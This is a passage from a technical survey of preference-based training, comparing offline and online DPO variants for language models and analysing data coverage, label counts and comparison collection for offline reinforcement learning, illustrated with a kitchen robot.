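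The classification result suggests that ranking accuracy is a poor way to choose between offline policies. A policy's implicit reward can be used to rank the two responses in a pair. The offline policies ranked 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly and the online policies fewer than half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Even among the offline runs, accuracy had little to do with win rate. A robot policy could likewise rank recorded clips correctly and still act badly.

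Suppose a model gives probability 0.2 to each of two recorded responses, A and B, and 0.6 to an unrecorded response, C, and that A is labeled as better than B. Offline training could change the three probabilities to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.89. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585, because A has become ten times as likely as B. But the model now writes C most of the time, and the data contain no information about C's quality. If training used fresh pairs sampled from the model, about one in five would compare C with A or B, and training would lower C's probability if it scored poorly. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the dataset's preferred responses did become less likely during training, with the largest drop in the offline runs.

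Fresh samples help only if the preference model scores them correctly. It was more accurate than the policies at classifying new responses, but its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data.

Tang and colleagues also looked for better offline data and found that it helped if at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model. Pairs with one response from an early online policy and one from a later policy differed clearly in quality but were much less useful. Learning from differences between models therefore seems to work only if the responses are reasonably close to what the model being trained already writes.

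### Refreshing the samples every few updates

Lanchantin and colleagues ran their comparison on a larger and newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For chat, they trained for up to 1,500 updates on 1,000 user prompts, with 32 prompts per update. At $s=10$, the copy of the model that writes the responses received new weights every 10 updates, or up to 150 times in total. A reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair. For mathematics, each pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. They skipped prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect.

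The table gives accuracy on the Math500 problem set and win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judge compares each response with one from a baseline model. The win rates are corrected for the judge's tendency to favour long responses. A dash marks a setting without a reported result.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
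| None (seed model) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | – | – | 58.9 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | – |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 58.1 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval under GPT-4-1106 but by 5 on Math500. Much of that difference arises because online DPO's total gain was also far smaller in mathematics. Offline DPO achieved 46% of that gain on AlpacaEval under GPT-4-1106, 24% under GPT-4o and 56% on Math500. Semi-online training came close to online training everywhere. But an interval of $s=100$ was too unstable for the chat task, so the longest safe interval depends on the task and settings.

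The chat comparison is better controlled than the mathematics one because all its DPO runs kept the same reference policy. In mathematics, the semi-online and online runs updated the reference policy along with the copy of the model that wrote responses, while the offline run kept it fixed, so some of the 5-point gap may come from that difference. However, the reward model used for chat gave long responses higher scores, and responses grew longer in the semi-online and online runs. AlpacaEval's length correction reduces this problem but may not remove it.

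Online training can also reduce performance on tasks it doesn't cover. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and math prompts together raised it to 57.3%.

Even the offline runs had unusually suitable data, since Llama itself had written both responses in every pair. The gap therefore measures how much is lost when a model trains on its own older samples instead of fresh ones. A team that starts with another model's responses, or a robot operator's movements, may lose more.

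Online training also had an advantage in this experiment that Tang and colleagues had ruled out. The answer checker had the correct solutions, and the chat reward model had been trained on preferences from outside the experiment, so each score for a new response added information that the offline pairs did not contain.

### Why new samples help without new labels

The result of Tang and colleagues is harder to explain, because their preference model learned only from the offline dataset. The model can't contain more information about human preferences than the dataset does, and sampling from the policy adds none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under idealised conditions, training a policy through a reward model produces the same policy as training it directly on the preference data. The policy and the reward model must be able to represent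 exactly the same reward functions, and training must find the exact optimum of each objective. The proof holds for datasets of any size or coverage.

Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation for the gap in practice is that judging a response is often easier than producing one. For example, checking whether a summary mentions the main event of a story is easier than writing a good summary. A reward model can therefore learn a fairly simple rule from the pairs, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well under simple rules. Offline training has to find the more complicated policy directly, and many bad policies fit the same pairs. In controlled tests on summarisation, Swamy and colleagues found evidence against several rival explanations, including the idea that online training merely stays closer to the reference policy, but they can't fully rule out that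 these factors contribute. If their explanation is right, fresh samples should help less on tasks where a good response is as easy to produce as to recognise.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found direct evidence that reward models are easier to learn than policies. They trained the same network on the same preference pairs both as an ordinary reward model, which outputs a single number for a response, and as a DPO policy, whose implicit reward adds up log-ratios over all the tokens. The reward model's predictions were closer to the true preference probabilities, which came from a larger model acting as the judge, and it was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 responses. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the policy could memorise all of them, while the reward model did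 no better than guessing. The policy's ability to fit noise is a serious weakness when the dataset is small and fixed.

A policy network can also be too limited to represent the best behaviour. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that training a reward model first can then still lead to the best policy the network can represent. DPO may produce a worse one, and sampling fresh responses for DPO does not close this gap. This could matter for a robot whose policy must run on a small onboard computer.

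### Getting more out of fixed data

Offline training is simple and fast. In *HUMANLINE*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) found that online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as an offline version. Offline training is also less exposed to errors in the model that scores new responses. If that model is wrong often enough, it will keep rewarding the policy's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO, a form of semi-online training in which a learned preference model labels new responses in each round. They measured the average win rate against the SFT model's responses and the dataset's preferred ones. With clean labels, iterative DPO averaged 72.7% and DPO 63.3%. When each original label had a 30% chance of being flipped, iterative DPO still led by 54.4% to 49.1%. At 45%, an extreme level of noise, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while DPO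 averaged 37.6%.

**Preference distillation** tries to get the benefit of a reward model without any new responses. The method of Zhang and colleagues, DP3O, first trains a preference model on the fixed pairs. It then trains the policy on the same pairs, replacing each label with a mixture of the label and the model's prediction. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the target probability is

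$$q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p(y_w\succ y_l)$$

where $\hat p$ is the preference model's prediction and $\alpha$ is the weight on the original label. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary DPO. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a prediction of 0.7, the target is 0.85. Where DPO would keep pushing the two responses apart, this loss is lowest when the policy's implicit preference reaches 0.85. At $\beta=0.1$, this is a log-ratio difference of about 17.

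On a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with clean labels, the results were:

| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O closed only half the gap to iterative DPO in this test, though Zhang and colleagues call their performance comparable. DP3O was more robust to bad labels. When each label had a 30% chance of being flipped, its win rate was 59.6%, higher than both alternatives. Training also worked better with a preference model as the teacher than with another DPO policy. This fits the view that part of the advantage of online training comes from having a separate model to judge responses.

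**Humanline** changes the loss instead of the labels. Liu and colleagues start from prospect theory, the account of human judgement behind KTO. They argue that people misjudge how likely a model is to produce each output, and that training should follow this perceived distribution. Sampling from the current model approximates it better than old data does. From this they derive two changes to losses such as DPO, KTO and GRPO:

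- Every $k$ updates, the reference policy receives the weights the policy had one update earlier.
- The ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probability for each token stays within fixed limits, about 0.22 to 4.48 in most of their tests. Tokens outside those limits do not affect the update.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on a fixed dataset and evaluated on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table gives length-corrected win rates, with uncorrected ones in brackets.

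| Loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) |
| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) |

When scores are corrected for length, the gap between offline and online training almost disappears. In the uncorrected scores, Humanline still trails online training, especially with KTO. GRPO with Humanline took about twice as long as plain offline training, but was still more than six times as fast as online training.

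The choice of data still matters. When Liu and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on responses from a smaller Gemma, Humanline DPO reached a corrected win rate of 67.5%, against 66.5% for online DPO. With responses from Llama, it reached only 56.3%. It is useful to check the probability that the starting model assigns to each recorded response. Training on the least likely quarter of the data gave clearly worse results than training on the rest. Another model's responses can apparently work well if the model being trained might have produced them.

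These results are stronger evidence for the training method than for the psychological theory behind it. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference policy, which might help for reasons unrelated to human perception. Updating it also removes the fixed constraint that keeps a policy near its starting point. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but a robot's developers would need another way to stop the policy from drifting into movements that aren't in the recorded data.

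### When a sample moves a robot or calls a live service

Training offline probably hurts agents that act over many steps more than it hurts language models, because online training lets these agents learn to recover from their own mistakes. For example, a kitchen robot can pick up a fork it has dropped. Swamy and colleagues point out that this benefit doesn't obviously apply to a language model writing one response, since it normally can't take back a token. Judging is probably easier than doing for agents like the robot too, as it is much easier to see that a glass is upright than to place it that way.

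But fresh samples also take far longer to collect with a robot than with a language model. The full chat run by Lanchantin and colleagues had 1,500 updates with 32 pairs each, so it needed at least 96,000 responses. If every response were a one-minute episode in the kitchen, the robot would need 1,600 hours, or about 67 days without a break, plus time to put the dirty dishes back between episodes. Semi-online training lets the robot collect many episodes before it needs new weights, and lets several robots work in parallel, though it doesn't reduce the total robot time. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest it for agents with long episodes because training can continue while the episodes run.

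Repeated sampling causes other problems for an agent that uses a live service. A chatbot can answer the same prompt eight times and discard seven answers, but if an agent books a flight eight times, somebody has to cancel seven bookings, and the price may have changed between the first attempt and the last. Developers can avoid some of this by running the agent on a simulated copy of the service, but then the result depends on how closely the copy matches the real one.

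*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a single extra round of collection helps, which is the most useful thing to know when samples are expensive. The test used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and kept the total number of labels fixed. Offline DPO used pairs from the starting model only. BPO took half of its pairs from the starting model and half from the partly trained one, which also became the new reference policy. The win rate against human-written summaries rose from 72.0% with offline DPO to 80.2% with BPO, and on a test of helpful dialogue it rose from 82.2% to 89.1%.

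The new samples probably don't account for all of the improvement. On summaries, BPO with two rounds beat DPO with new responses at every update and a fixed reference policy (77.2% win rate), so moving the reference policy must have helped too. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so people might see a smaller improvement.

Still, a second round would be practical for the kitchen robot. Its makers could use 100 of their 200 comparisons on the existing recordings, train a policy, and let it clear tables for an hour or two. The other 100 comparisons would then cover clips of the robot's own behaviour, including mistakes that its operators never made. Strictly, this is no longer offline training, and someone would need to be ready to stop the robot.

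## Checking whether the recorded data is sufficient

Developers who cannot collect a second round of data need to know whether the first is sufficient to train a good policy. Theorists have worked out what the recorded data must contain for preference comparisons to lead to such a policy, how many labels are enough in the worst case, and when no number of labels would help.

### Two measures of coverage

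Coverage is the extent to which the recorded data contains the situations and actions that a good policy would produce. Theorists measure it by dividing the probability that the good policy does something by the probability that the behaviour policy, which produced the recordings, did it. A ratio of 100 means that the good policy would do it 100 times as often as the behaviour policy did. If the behaviour policy never did it, the ratio is infinite.

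Let $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $\mu$ be the behaviour policy. Per-step coverage is the largest ratio for any single step, state and action. Whole-trajectory coverage is the largest ratio for any complete trajectory $\tau$:

$$C_{\text{step}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)},\qquad C_{\text{traj}}=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\mu}(\tau)}$$

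Lower numbers mean better coverage. Suppose the kitchen robot has to place ten pieces of cutlery in a basket. The pieces arrive in a fixed order, each can go in either way up, and no placement affects the next. A good policy always places a piece the right way up, while in the recordings the robot chooses at random and is right half the time. At each step the ratio is 1 divided by 1/2, so $C_{\text{step}}=2$. The probability that a recorded episode has all ten pieces the right way up is $(1/2)^{10}$, so $C_{\text{traj}}=1{,}024$. In 1,000 recorded episodes, about 500 would show the right action at any given step, but there is a 38% chance that no episode would show all ten right actions. With 300 pieces, $C_{\text{step}}$ would still be 2 and $C_{\text{traj}}$ would be about $2\times10^{90}$.

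The per-step ratio stays small only because earlier actions don't affect later states. If one badly placed fork jammed the basket, the robot could reach the tenth piece with an unjammed basket only after nine right actions. It would reach that state in one of every 512 recorded episodes and take the right action in half of those, so $C_{\text{step}}$ would also be 1,024.

Language models always have this problem, because their state contains all the text so far. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) point out in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the two measures essentially coincide in this case. The same should be true of a tool-using agent whose state is the full transcript of its calls. The requirement may be much easier to meet for a robot that can see everything relevant in its current camera image. But if the robot has to remember which fork it left behind a bowl, its state also includes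 some of its history.

### Pessimism as an algorithm

A learner that simply optimizes the best-fitting reward model is safe only if the data covers every policy it might choose, which no realistic dataset does. A pessimistic learner needs good coverage of only one good policy.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this principle into an algorithm called FREEHAND:

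1. Fit a reward function to the comparisons in the usual way.
2. Keep every reward function that explains the labels almost as well.
3. Work out each policy's lowest score under any of these rewards, and choose the policy whose lowest score is highest.

If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards kept in step 2, the chosen policy is

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[r(\tau)]\right)$$

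The second term subtracts the average reward of the recordings, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Suppose that two reward functions, A and B, both fit the labels on clips of the robot handling glasses:

| Policy | Score under A | Score under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip the glass from outside | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hook the gripper inside the rim | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

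If A fits slightly better, an ordinary learner chooses the grip inside the rim, while FREEHAND chooses the outside grip. A policy that reproduced the recorded behaviour would score exactly 0 under every reward, so the worst-case score of the policy FREEHAND chooses can't be below 0. As long as the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, that policy is therefore at least as good as the recorded behaviour on average.

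Zhan and colleagues also bound how far the result can fall short of any target policy. With $N$ labelled pairs, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$J(\pi_{\text{target}})-J(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2\,\kappa^2\log(M/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $M$ measures how many different reward functions the model can represent. Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many pairs.

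The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little we learn from a label when judges nearly always agree. In the Bradley-Terry model, it equals $e^R+2+e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible difference in reward between two trajectories. It is about 5 for $R=1$ and 150 for $R=5$. About 99.3% of judges would choose the better trajectory at a reward difference of 5 and 99.8% at a difference of 6, so telling these differences apart takes a great many labels.

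$C_r$ measures coverage, taking into account which reward functions are possible. For a candidate reward $r$ and true reward $r^*$, let $\Delta_r$ be the error that $r$ makes in the difference between two trajectories. Then

$$C_r=\max_r\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0\sim\pi_{\text{target}},\,\tau_1\sim\mu}[\Delta_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\tau_1\sim\mu}[\Delta_r^2]}}$$

$C_r^2$ is large if a reward can look accurate on the recorded pairs and still be badly wrong about the target policy, but it is never more than $C_{\text{traj}}$. In the cutlery task, $C_r^2$ is about 512 if the reward can be any function of the whole episode. The worst case is a reward that is wrong only about perfect episodes, which make up one in 1,024 recordings.

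If the reward is a sum over the ten pieces, $C_r^2$ drops to 5. In the worst case, the reward is off by the same amount, say 0.1, for every correct placement. A perfect episode has ten correct placements and an average recording has five, so the error in the difference between their rewards averages 0.5. For two recordings, the mean squared error in that difference is 0.05, and $0.5^2 / 0.05 = 5$. Assuming that the reward is a sum therefore reduces the number of labels needed about 100-fold.

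This guarantee assumes the transition probabilities are known. When they aren't, Zhan and colleagues also keep every transition rule that fits the recordings and take the worst case over those too. This adds a second term to the bound, but learning the transitions needs only per-step coverage.

The guarantee describes what is achievable with the data, but practical methods may do worse. Step 3 is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues sketch an approximate version that trains a policy and a reward model against each other, but Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Reward Labeling*, wrote that nobody yet knew how to implement such algorithms. DPO relies on its reference policy instead of a worst-case search. Jia and colleagues prove a bound for DPO, but only when transitions are deterministic and the data has good per-step coverage of every policy that DPO could return.

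### When comparisons cannot reveal the reward

Per-step coverage is usually enough in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where every recorded action has its own reward. Zhan and colleagues prove that it can be insufficient when the labels compare whole trajectories, even if the true reward is the sum of per-step rewards.

Their proof uses a dataset with only two different trajectories. Suppose the kitchen robot places a knife and then a fork. In half of the recordings the knife points up and the fork down, and in the other half the reverse. Each action appears half the time at its step, so $C_{\text{step}}=2$. Suppose also that the judges want either both pieces up or both down, and give one point for each piece they like. Every recording then scores 1 in both cases, so the labels are random and no number of them would reveal which the judges want. Any policy the learner chooses falls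 at least one point short of the best score of 2 under one of the two rewards. If the judges scored each piece separately, one episode would be enough to tell which reward is correct.

Here $C_{\text{traj}}$ is infinite because no recording has both pieces the same way up, so it correctly indicates that the data is insufficient. Zhan and colleagues also construct problems in which the shortfall can't shrink faster than $\sqrt{(C_{\text{traj}}-1)/N}$ as labels accumulate. The rewards in these problems can depend on the whole trajectory.

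### The cost of one label per episode

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reach a more encouraging result. They begin with episodes that each have a single numerical label $Y$, which equals the total reward on average. Their algorithm, OPAC, learns a reward $r$ for each step, a policy, and a critic $f$ that estimates the total reward still to come after an action. In each round it chooses the critic and the reward that minimise

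$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bellman}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}$ is how much higher the critic scores the current policy's actions than the recorded ones. Minimising it makes the critic as unfavourable to the policy as the other two terms allow, which is where the pessimism comes in.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bellman}}$ penalises a critic whose estimate at one step doesn't match the reward for that step plus its estimate at the next.
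- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the average squared difference between $Y$ and the sum of the learned rewards.

OPAC then multiplies the policy's probability of each action by $\exp(f/\eta)$, where $\eta$ controls the size of the change, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. After many rounds, it has a collection of policies and picks one at random for each new episode.

Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the networks can represent the true reward and the value estimates that the algorithm needs. With $n$ episodes of $H$ steps, Ren and Xie prove that OPAC's shortfall from the best policy is at most about

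$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}}{n}}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy therefore takes about $H^4C_{\text{step}}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. $C_{\text{step}}$ here concerns only the best policy.

They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the $H^2/\sqrt{n}$ rate in general. Their hard case has one state at each step, two actions, deterministic transitions and a $C_{\text{step}}$ of at most 2, so the difficulty comes entirely from the labels. With a reward after every action, the corresponding lower bound on the number of episodes grows as $H^3$. Compressing all the rewards into one label raises this bound by a factor of $H$.

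With constant coverage and an allowed shortfall of 1 point, $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ grows 16-fold, from 10,000 for 10 steps to 160,000 for 20. But a shortfall of 1 point is a stricter standard when the maximum is 20 points than when it is 10. If the allowed shortfall stays at 10% of the maximum, the figure for 20 steps is 40,000, a fourfold increase. Only the growth is meaningful, because these figures leave out the unknown constants.

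For comparisons, OPAC replaces the squared loss with the Bradley-Terry loss and keeps the same dependence on $H$, $C_{\text{step}}$ and $n$. The lower bound covers only numerical labels. Ren and Xie's bound for comparisons also contains constants that depend on the preference model. They treat these constants as fixed, but their size could matter a great deal. If total rewards can differ by as much as $H$, the factor $\kappa$ from the earlier guarantee is about 22,000 for 10 steps and 485 million for 20. Jia and colleagues, who prove a similar bound, describe this exponential growth as a fundamental property of the Bradley-Terry model. The growth would be less severe if judges responded to an episode's average quality instead of its total, but then each action would affect the label less.

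Another way to limit the relevant range is to ask judges about single actions. Zhan and colleagues analyse judges who see one state and choose the better of two actions, assuming that the best policy takes over afterwards. What matters then is the range of the advantages, which can be much smaller than the range of total rewards. The data has to cover the states that the best policy visits, and one action in each pair has to be drawn from all the available actions. Judges also have to foresee the long-run effects of a small movement, which may be too hard for someone watching a robot arm.

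### Why one result needs less coverage than the other

The knife-and-fork dataset has a $C_{\text{step}}$ of only 2, yet no algorithm can learn from it. This doesn't contradict Ren and Xie, because they assume that a single policy produced all the recordings and chose every action from the current state alone. Such a policy couldn't have produced this dataset, since it would have to remember how it placed the knife when placing the fork. If such a policy placed each piece up or down at random, all four combinations would be equally common. One pair of episodes in eight would then compare both pieces up with both pieces down, and judges would soon reveal which they wanted.

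The proof depends on a lemma by Jia and colleagues, which Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, later tightened by replacing a factor of $H^3$ with $H$. Let $g_h$ be the error in the learned reward at step $h$. Then

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_h g_h\right]\right)^2\le H\,C_{\text{step}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\left(\sum_h g_h\right)^2\right]$$

A small total error on the recordings therefore guarantees a small average error on the new policy. Large errors at different steps cannot cancel out in every recording, because a policy without memory combines each way of reaching a state with each way of continuing from it. Errors that cancel in one combination add up in another, where the labels can be used to detect them.

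In the knife-and-fork task, suppose confusing the two possible rewards produces an error of +1 for each piece pointing up and −1 for each pointing down. When the placements are independent, the squared total error averages 2 over the recordings, so the right-hand side is $2\times2\times2=8$. A policy that points both pieces up has a total error of 2, so the left-hand side is 4 and the inequality holds. In the dataset with two trajectories, the errors always cancel, so the inequality fails because the right-hand side is 0 while the left is still 4.

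Real data could easily break this assumption. Suppose one operator always points the knife up and the fork down, and another does the reverse. Neither needs any memory, but in the pooled recordings, the knife's direction identifies the operator and therefore predicts the fork's. Analysing the operators separately doesn't solve the problem, because neither ever points both pieces the same way. The kitchen robot's makers pooled recordings from several people and an old control program, so they can't assume the per-step result applies.

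### When every step has to succeed

A sum over steps sometimes misdescribes the goal. For example, if one broken glass ruins the whole job, an episode is worth 1 when every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie prove that any offline learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even when transitions are deterministic and $C_{\text{step}}$ is at most 2.

The difficulty resembles that of a combination lock with $H$ switches, where a failed attempt doesn't reveal which switches were wrong. Ren and Xie show that in the worst case the expected shortfall is at least

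$$\frac14\left(1-n\,2^{1-H}\right)$$

Getting below 1/8 therefore takes more than 256 episodes when the horizon is 10 steps and more than 262,144 when it is 20. This doubling of the horizon multiplies the requirement by 1,024, compared with 16 when the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step.

In the ten-piece cutlery task, judges who count correct placements will tend to prefer an episode with seven to one with four. Judges who care only about complete success have no reason to prefer either. Only about one recording in 1,024 is a complete success, so these judges will rarely have a reason to prefer one recording to another. Developers can avoid this by asking judges to give credit for partial progress, provided that more progress makes an episode better.

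More skilled operators would also help. If they placed each piece correctly 95% of the time, about 60% of ten-piece episodes would succeed and $C_{\text{traj}}$ would be only 1.7. Long tasks require much higher accuracy. Over 300 steps, operators with 95% accuracy per step would succeed about once in five million episodes, while those with 99.9% accuracy would succeed 74% of the time.

Ren and Xie also identify goals between these extremes. They define two coefficients that measure how much information about individual steps is lost in the label and then in the value estimates. When both are moderate and the goal has a suitable step-by-step structure, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially in $H$.

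### What developers can check

Developers can't calculate either coverage ratio for the optimal policy, because they don't know what that policy does. The experiments in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) included training on the states the optimal policy would visit, but this was possible only because the researchers had complete models of their test problems.

If an action never appears in 1,000 independent episodes, its true frequency could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If a good policy takes this action in every episode, the ratio of the action's frequency under that policy to its true frequency in the recorded behavior could be anywhere from about 330 to infinity. The recordings also cannot establish that the judges' reward is a sum over steps, or that the camera shows everything relevant.

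Developers also can't use the bounds to decide how many labels to buy. For the robot's 300 actions and a shortfall of 10% of the maximum, $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ is 9 million, while its makers have 200 comparisons of short clips. Real tasks are probably much easier than the worst case, because similar movements tend to deserve similar rewards, which a network can learn together.

Some of the conditions are testable, however:

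- **Does the policy stay close to the data?** Once there is a candidate policy, developers can compare its choices in recorded states with what the operators did there. A grip that no operator used in a similar position is a warning. This check can't cover new states that the policy would reach by itself.
- **Does the behaviour depend on memory?** Developers can train one model to predict the next recorded action from the current observation, and another that also receives the earlier actions and the operator's identity. If the second predicts clearly better on held-out episodes, the per-step guarantee doesn't apply as it stands.
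- **Do the choices vary independently?** A table of how often each pair of choices occurs together would expose the knife-and-fork problem immediately. Ten two-way choices give 45 pairs, which is manageable. If the reward is a sum, checking pairs is enough, because the average squared total error depends only on how steps vary two at a time.
- **Do the labels settle the question?** Developers can fit several reward models to the same comparisons and score the candidate policy's behaviour with each. Strong disagreement means that the labels leave its quality open. Agreement is weaker evidence, since similar networks can make the same mistake.

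If the recordings lack a useful combination, labeling them further won't supply it. The robot's makers could instead ask operators to record a few dozen extra episodes and toss a coin before each placement to decide which way up the piece should go.

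## Collecting comparisons and modelling what they express

Once the recordings are good enough, developers have to choose which clips to compare, find someone to compare them, and decide how to interpret the answers. A person who prefers one clip may be reacting to what happened in it or to how well the robot chose its actions. Developers can infer different reward functions from the same answers depending on which of these they assume.

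### What to show and how many answers to collect

A longer clip shows more of an action's consequences, such as the trouble the pan across the lower rack causes later. But with one-minute clips, training would have to divide each label among 300 actions instead of 25, and watching 200 pairs would take almost seven hours. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) used 50-step segments for all its robot-arm and maze tasks, which would be ten seconds for the kitchen robot.

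Researchers usually ask judges to compare two clips at a time, but judges can also rank a list of clips. LiRE, a method that Choi and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds such a list through successive comparisons. An efficient way to place a new clip is to compare it with the middle clip in the list, then with the middle clip of the half where it belongs, and so on. Ranking ten clips this way takes at most 25 answers and gives 45 ordered pairs. But mistakes do more harm, because one wrong answer can put a clip in the wrong half and reverse several pairs. Yang and colleagues tested LiRE on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, where its scores averaged 60.5, compared with 31.5 for Preference Transformer, which learns from ordinary pairs.

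The number of labels needed varies widely. On a simulated hammering task, OPRIDE scored 13 with one label, 50 with 10, 76 with 20 and 79 with 30, and another 70 labels added less than a point. Another method needed 225 labels in a simulation of patients with sepsis. Developers working with a real robot can't measure how performance improves with more labels unless they run the robot. They can track how well the reward model predicts held-out comparisons, but that doesn't measure how well the policy will act.

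### Who gives the answers

Many control experiments use a program as the judge. It adds up the true reward in each clip, which is hidden from the learner, and prefers the clip with the higher total. These labels are free, and researchers can measure exactly how well the final policy does. Such experiments show whether an algorithm can recover a known reward from a given number of labels. They don't show whether people judge clips by total reward, because the researchers wrote that rule into the program. A program that knows the optimal policy can instead prefer the clip with less regret, but this doesn't show how people judge either.

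Some of these experiments don't test whether a method learns from the preference labels. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), the fuller version of Shin, Brown and Dragan's work on learning from stored recordings, compares training on true rewards with training on one constant reward for every action. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, the constant reward gave a score of 1,127 and the true reward 1,046. On a medium-sized maze, the constant reward gave 31 and the true reward 135. A method may therefore do well on the hopping data without having learned anything from its comparisons. The maze does test the labels, because the constant reward scores much lower there than the true one.

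Vision-language models can judge images of a robot without anyone writing a reward function. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, had GPT-4o judge simulated robots and found its labels less accurate than those from their own method. But they measured accuracy against a scripted judge that used the simulator's reward, so the test doesn't show how often GPT-4o agrees with people. Developers who want a model as a judge should first have people label a sample of the same pairs.

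Human answers are the only direct evidence of what people want, but the studies that collect them are small. Human judges also make mistakes and disagree with each other, which scripted judges usually don't.

### Choosing informative pairs without acting

The kitchen robot's 1,000 episodes contain 12,000 separate five-second clips, which make about 72 million pairs. Its makers can collect only 200 answers, and many random pairs would provide little information, such as two clips of the arm waiting. Methods for choosing better pairs usually work in rounds, retraining after each new answer or batch of answers before choosing again. The robot doesn't move during these rounds, but a judge has to be available while training runs.

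The simplest approach searches the recordings for pairs on which several reward models disagree. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* calls its version OPRL. It trains a group of reward models that differ in their random starting weights, samples many candidate pairs, and picks the pair with the highest

$$p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the fraction of the models that favour the first clip. With seven models, a 4–3 split scores 0.245 and a unanimous prediction scores 0.

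Choosing pairs by disagreement scored 93.5 in a small maze, compared with 78.2 for random pairs, on a scale where training with the true reward scores 100. In the medium maze it scored 86.4, compared with 71.6. Each maze used at most 15 labels. Random pairs did better on a motorway-merging task, scoring 110.1 to 89.0. These are averages of only three runs, and an average that gives less weight to extreme runs cuts the lead in the medium maze from 15 points to less than one. The advantage of choosing by disagreement is therefore uncertain.

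The OPRL experiments also included a pilot study in which six people each answered 100 random questions about the medium maze. The researchers then selected from those answers by disagreement. The resulting policy scored 122.6, close to the 134.6 achieved with the true reward, so ordinary human answers were good enough for this simple task. Pooling the answers worked better than using most individuals' answers alone, probably because there were more to select from.

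Choosing questions on which reward models disagree can waste some of them. Suppose the models disagree about which of two ways of knocking over a stack of plates is worse. The answer would improve the reward model but not the policy, since a good robot would do neither. Two newer methods select questions whose answers could change which policy is best.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask about behaviour that nobody recorded. Their method, Sim-OPRL, works as follows:

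1. Learn a model of the environment's transitions from the recordings.
2. Train several reward models on the answers collected so far.
3. For each reward model, find the best policy inside the learned environment, with a penalty for going where the transitions are uncertain.
4. Run these policies in the learned environment and ask about the two resulting trajectories on which the reward models disagree most.

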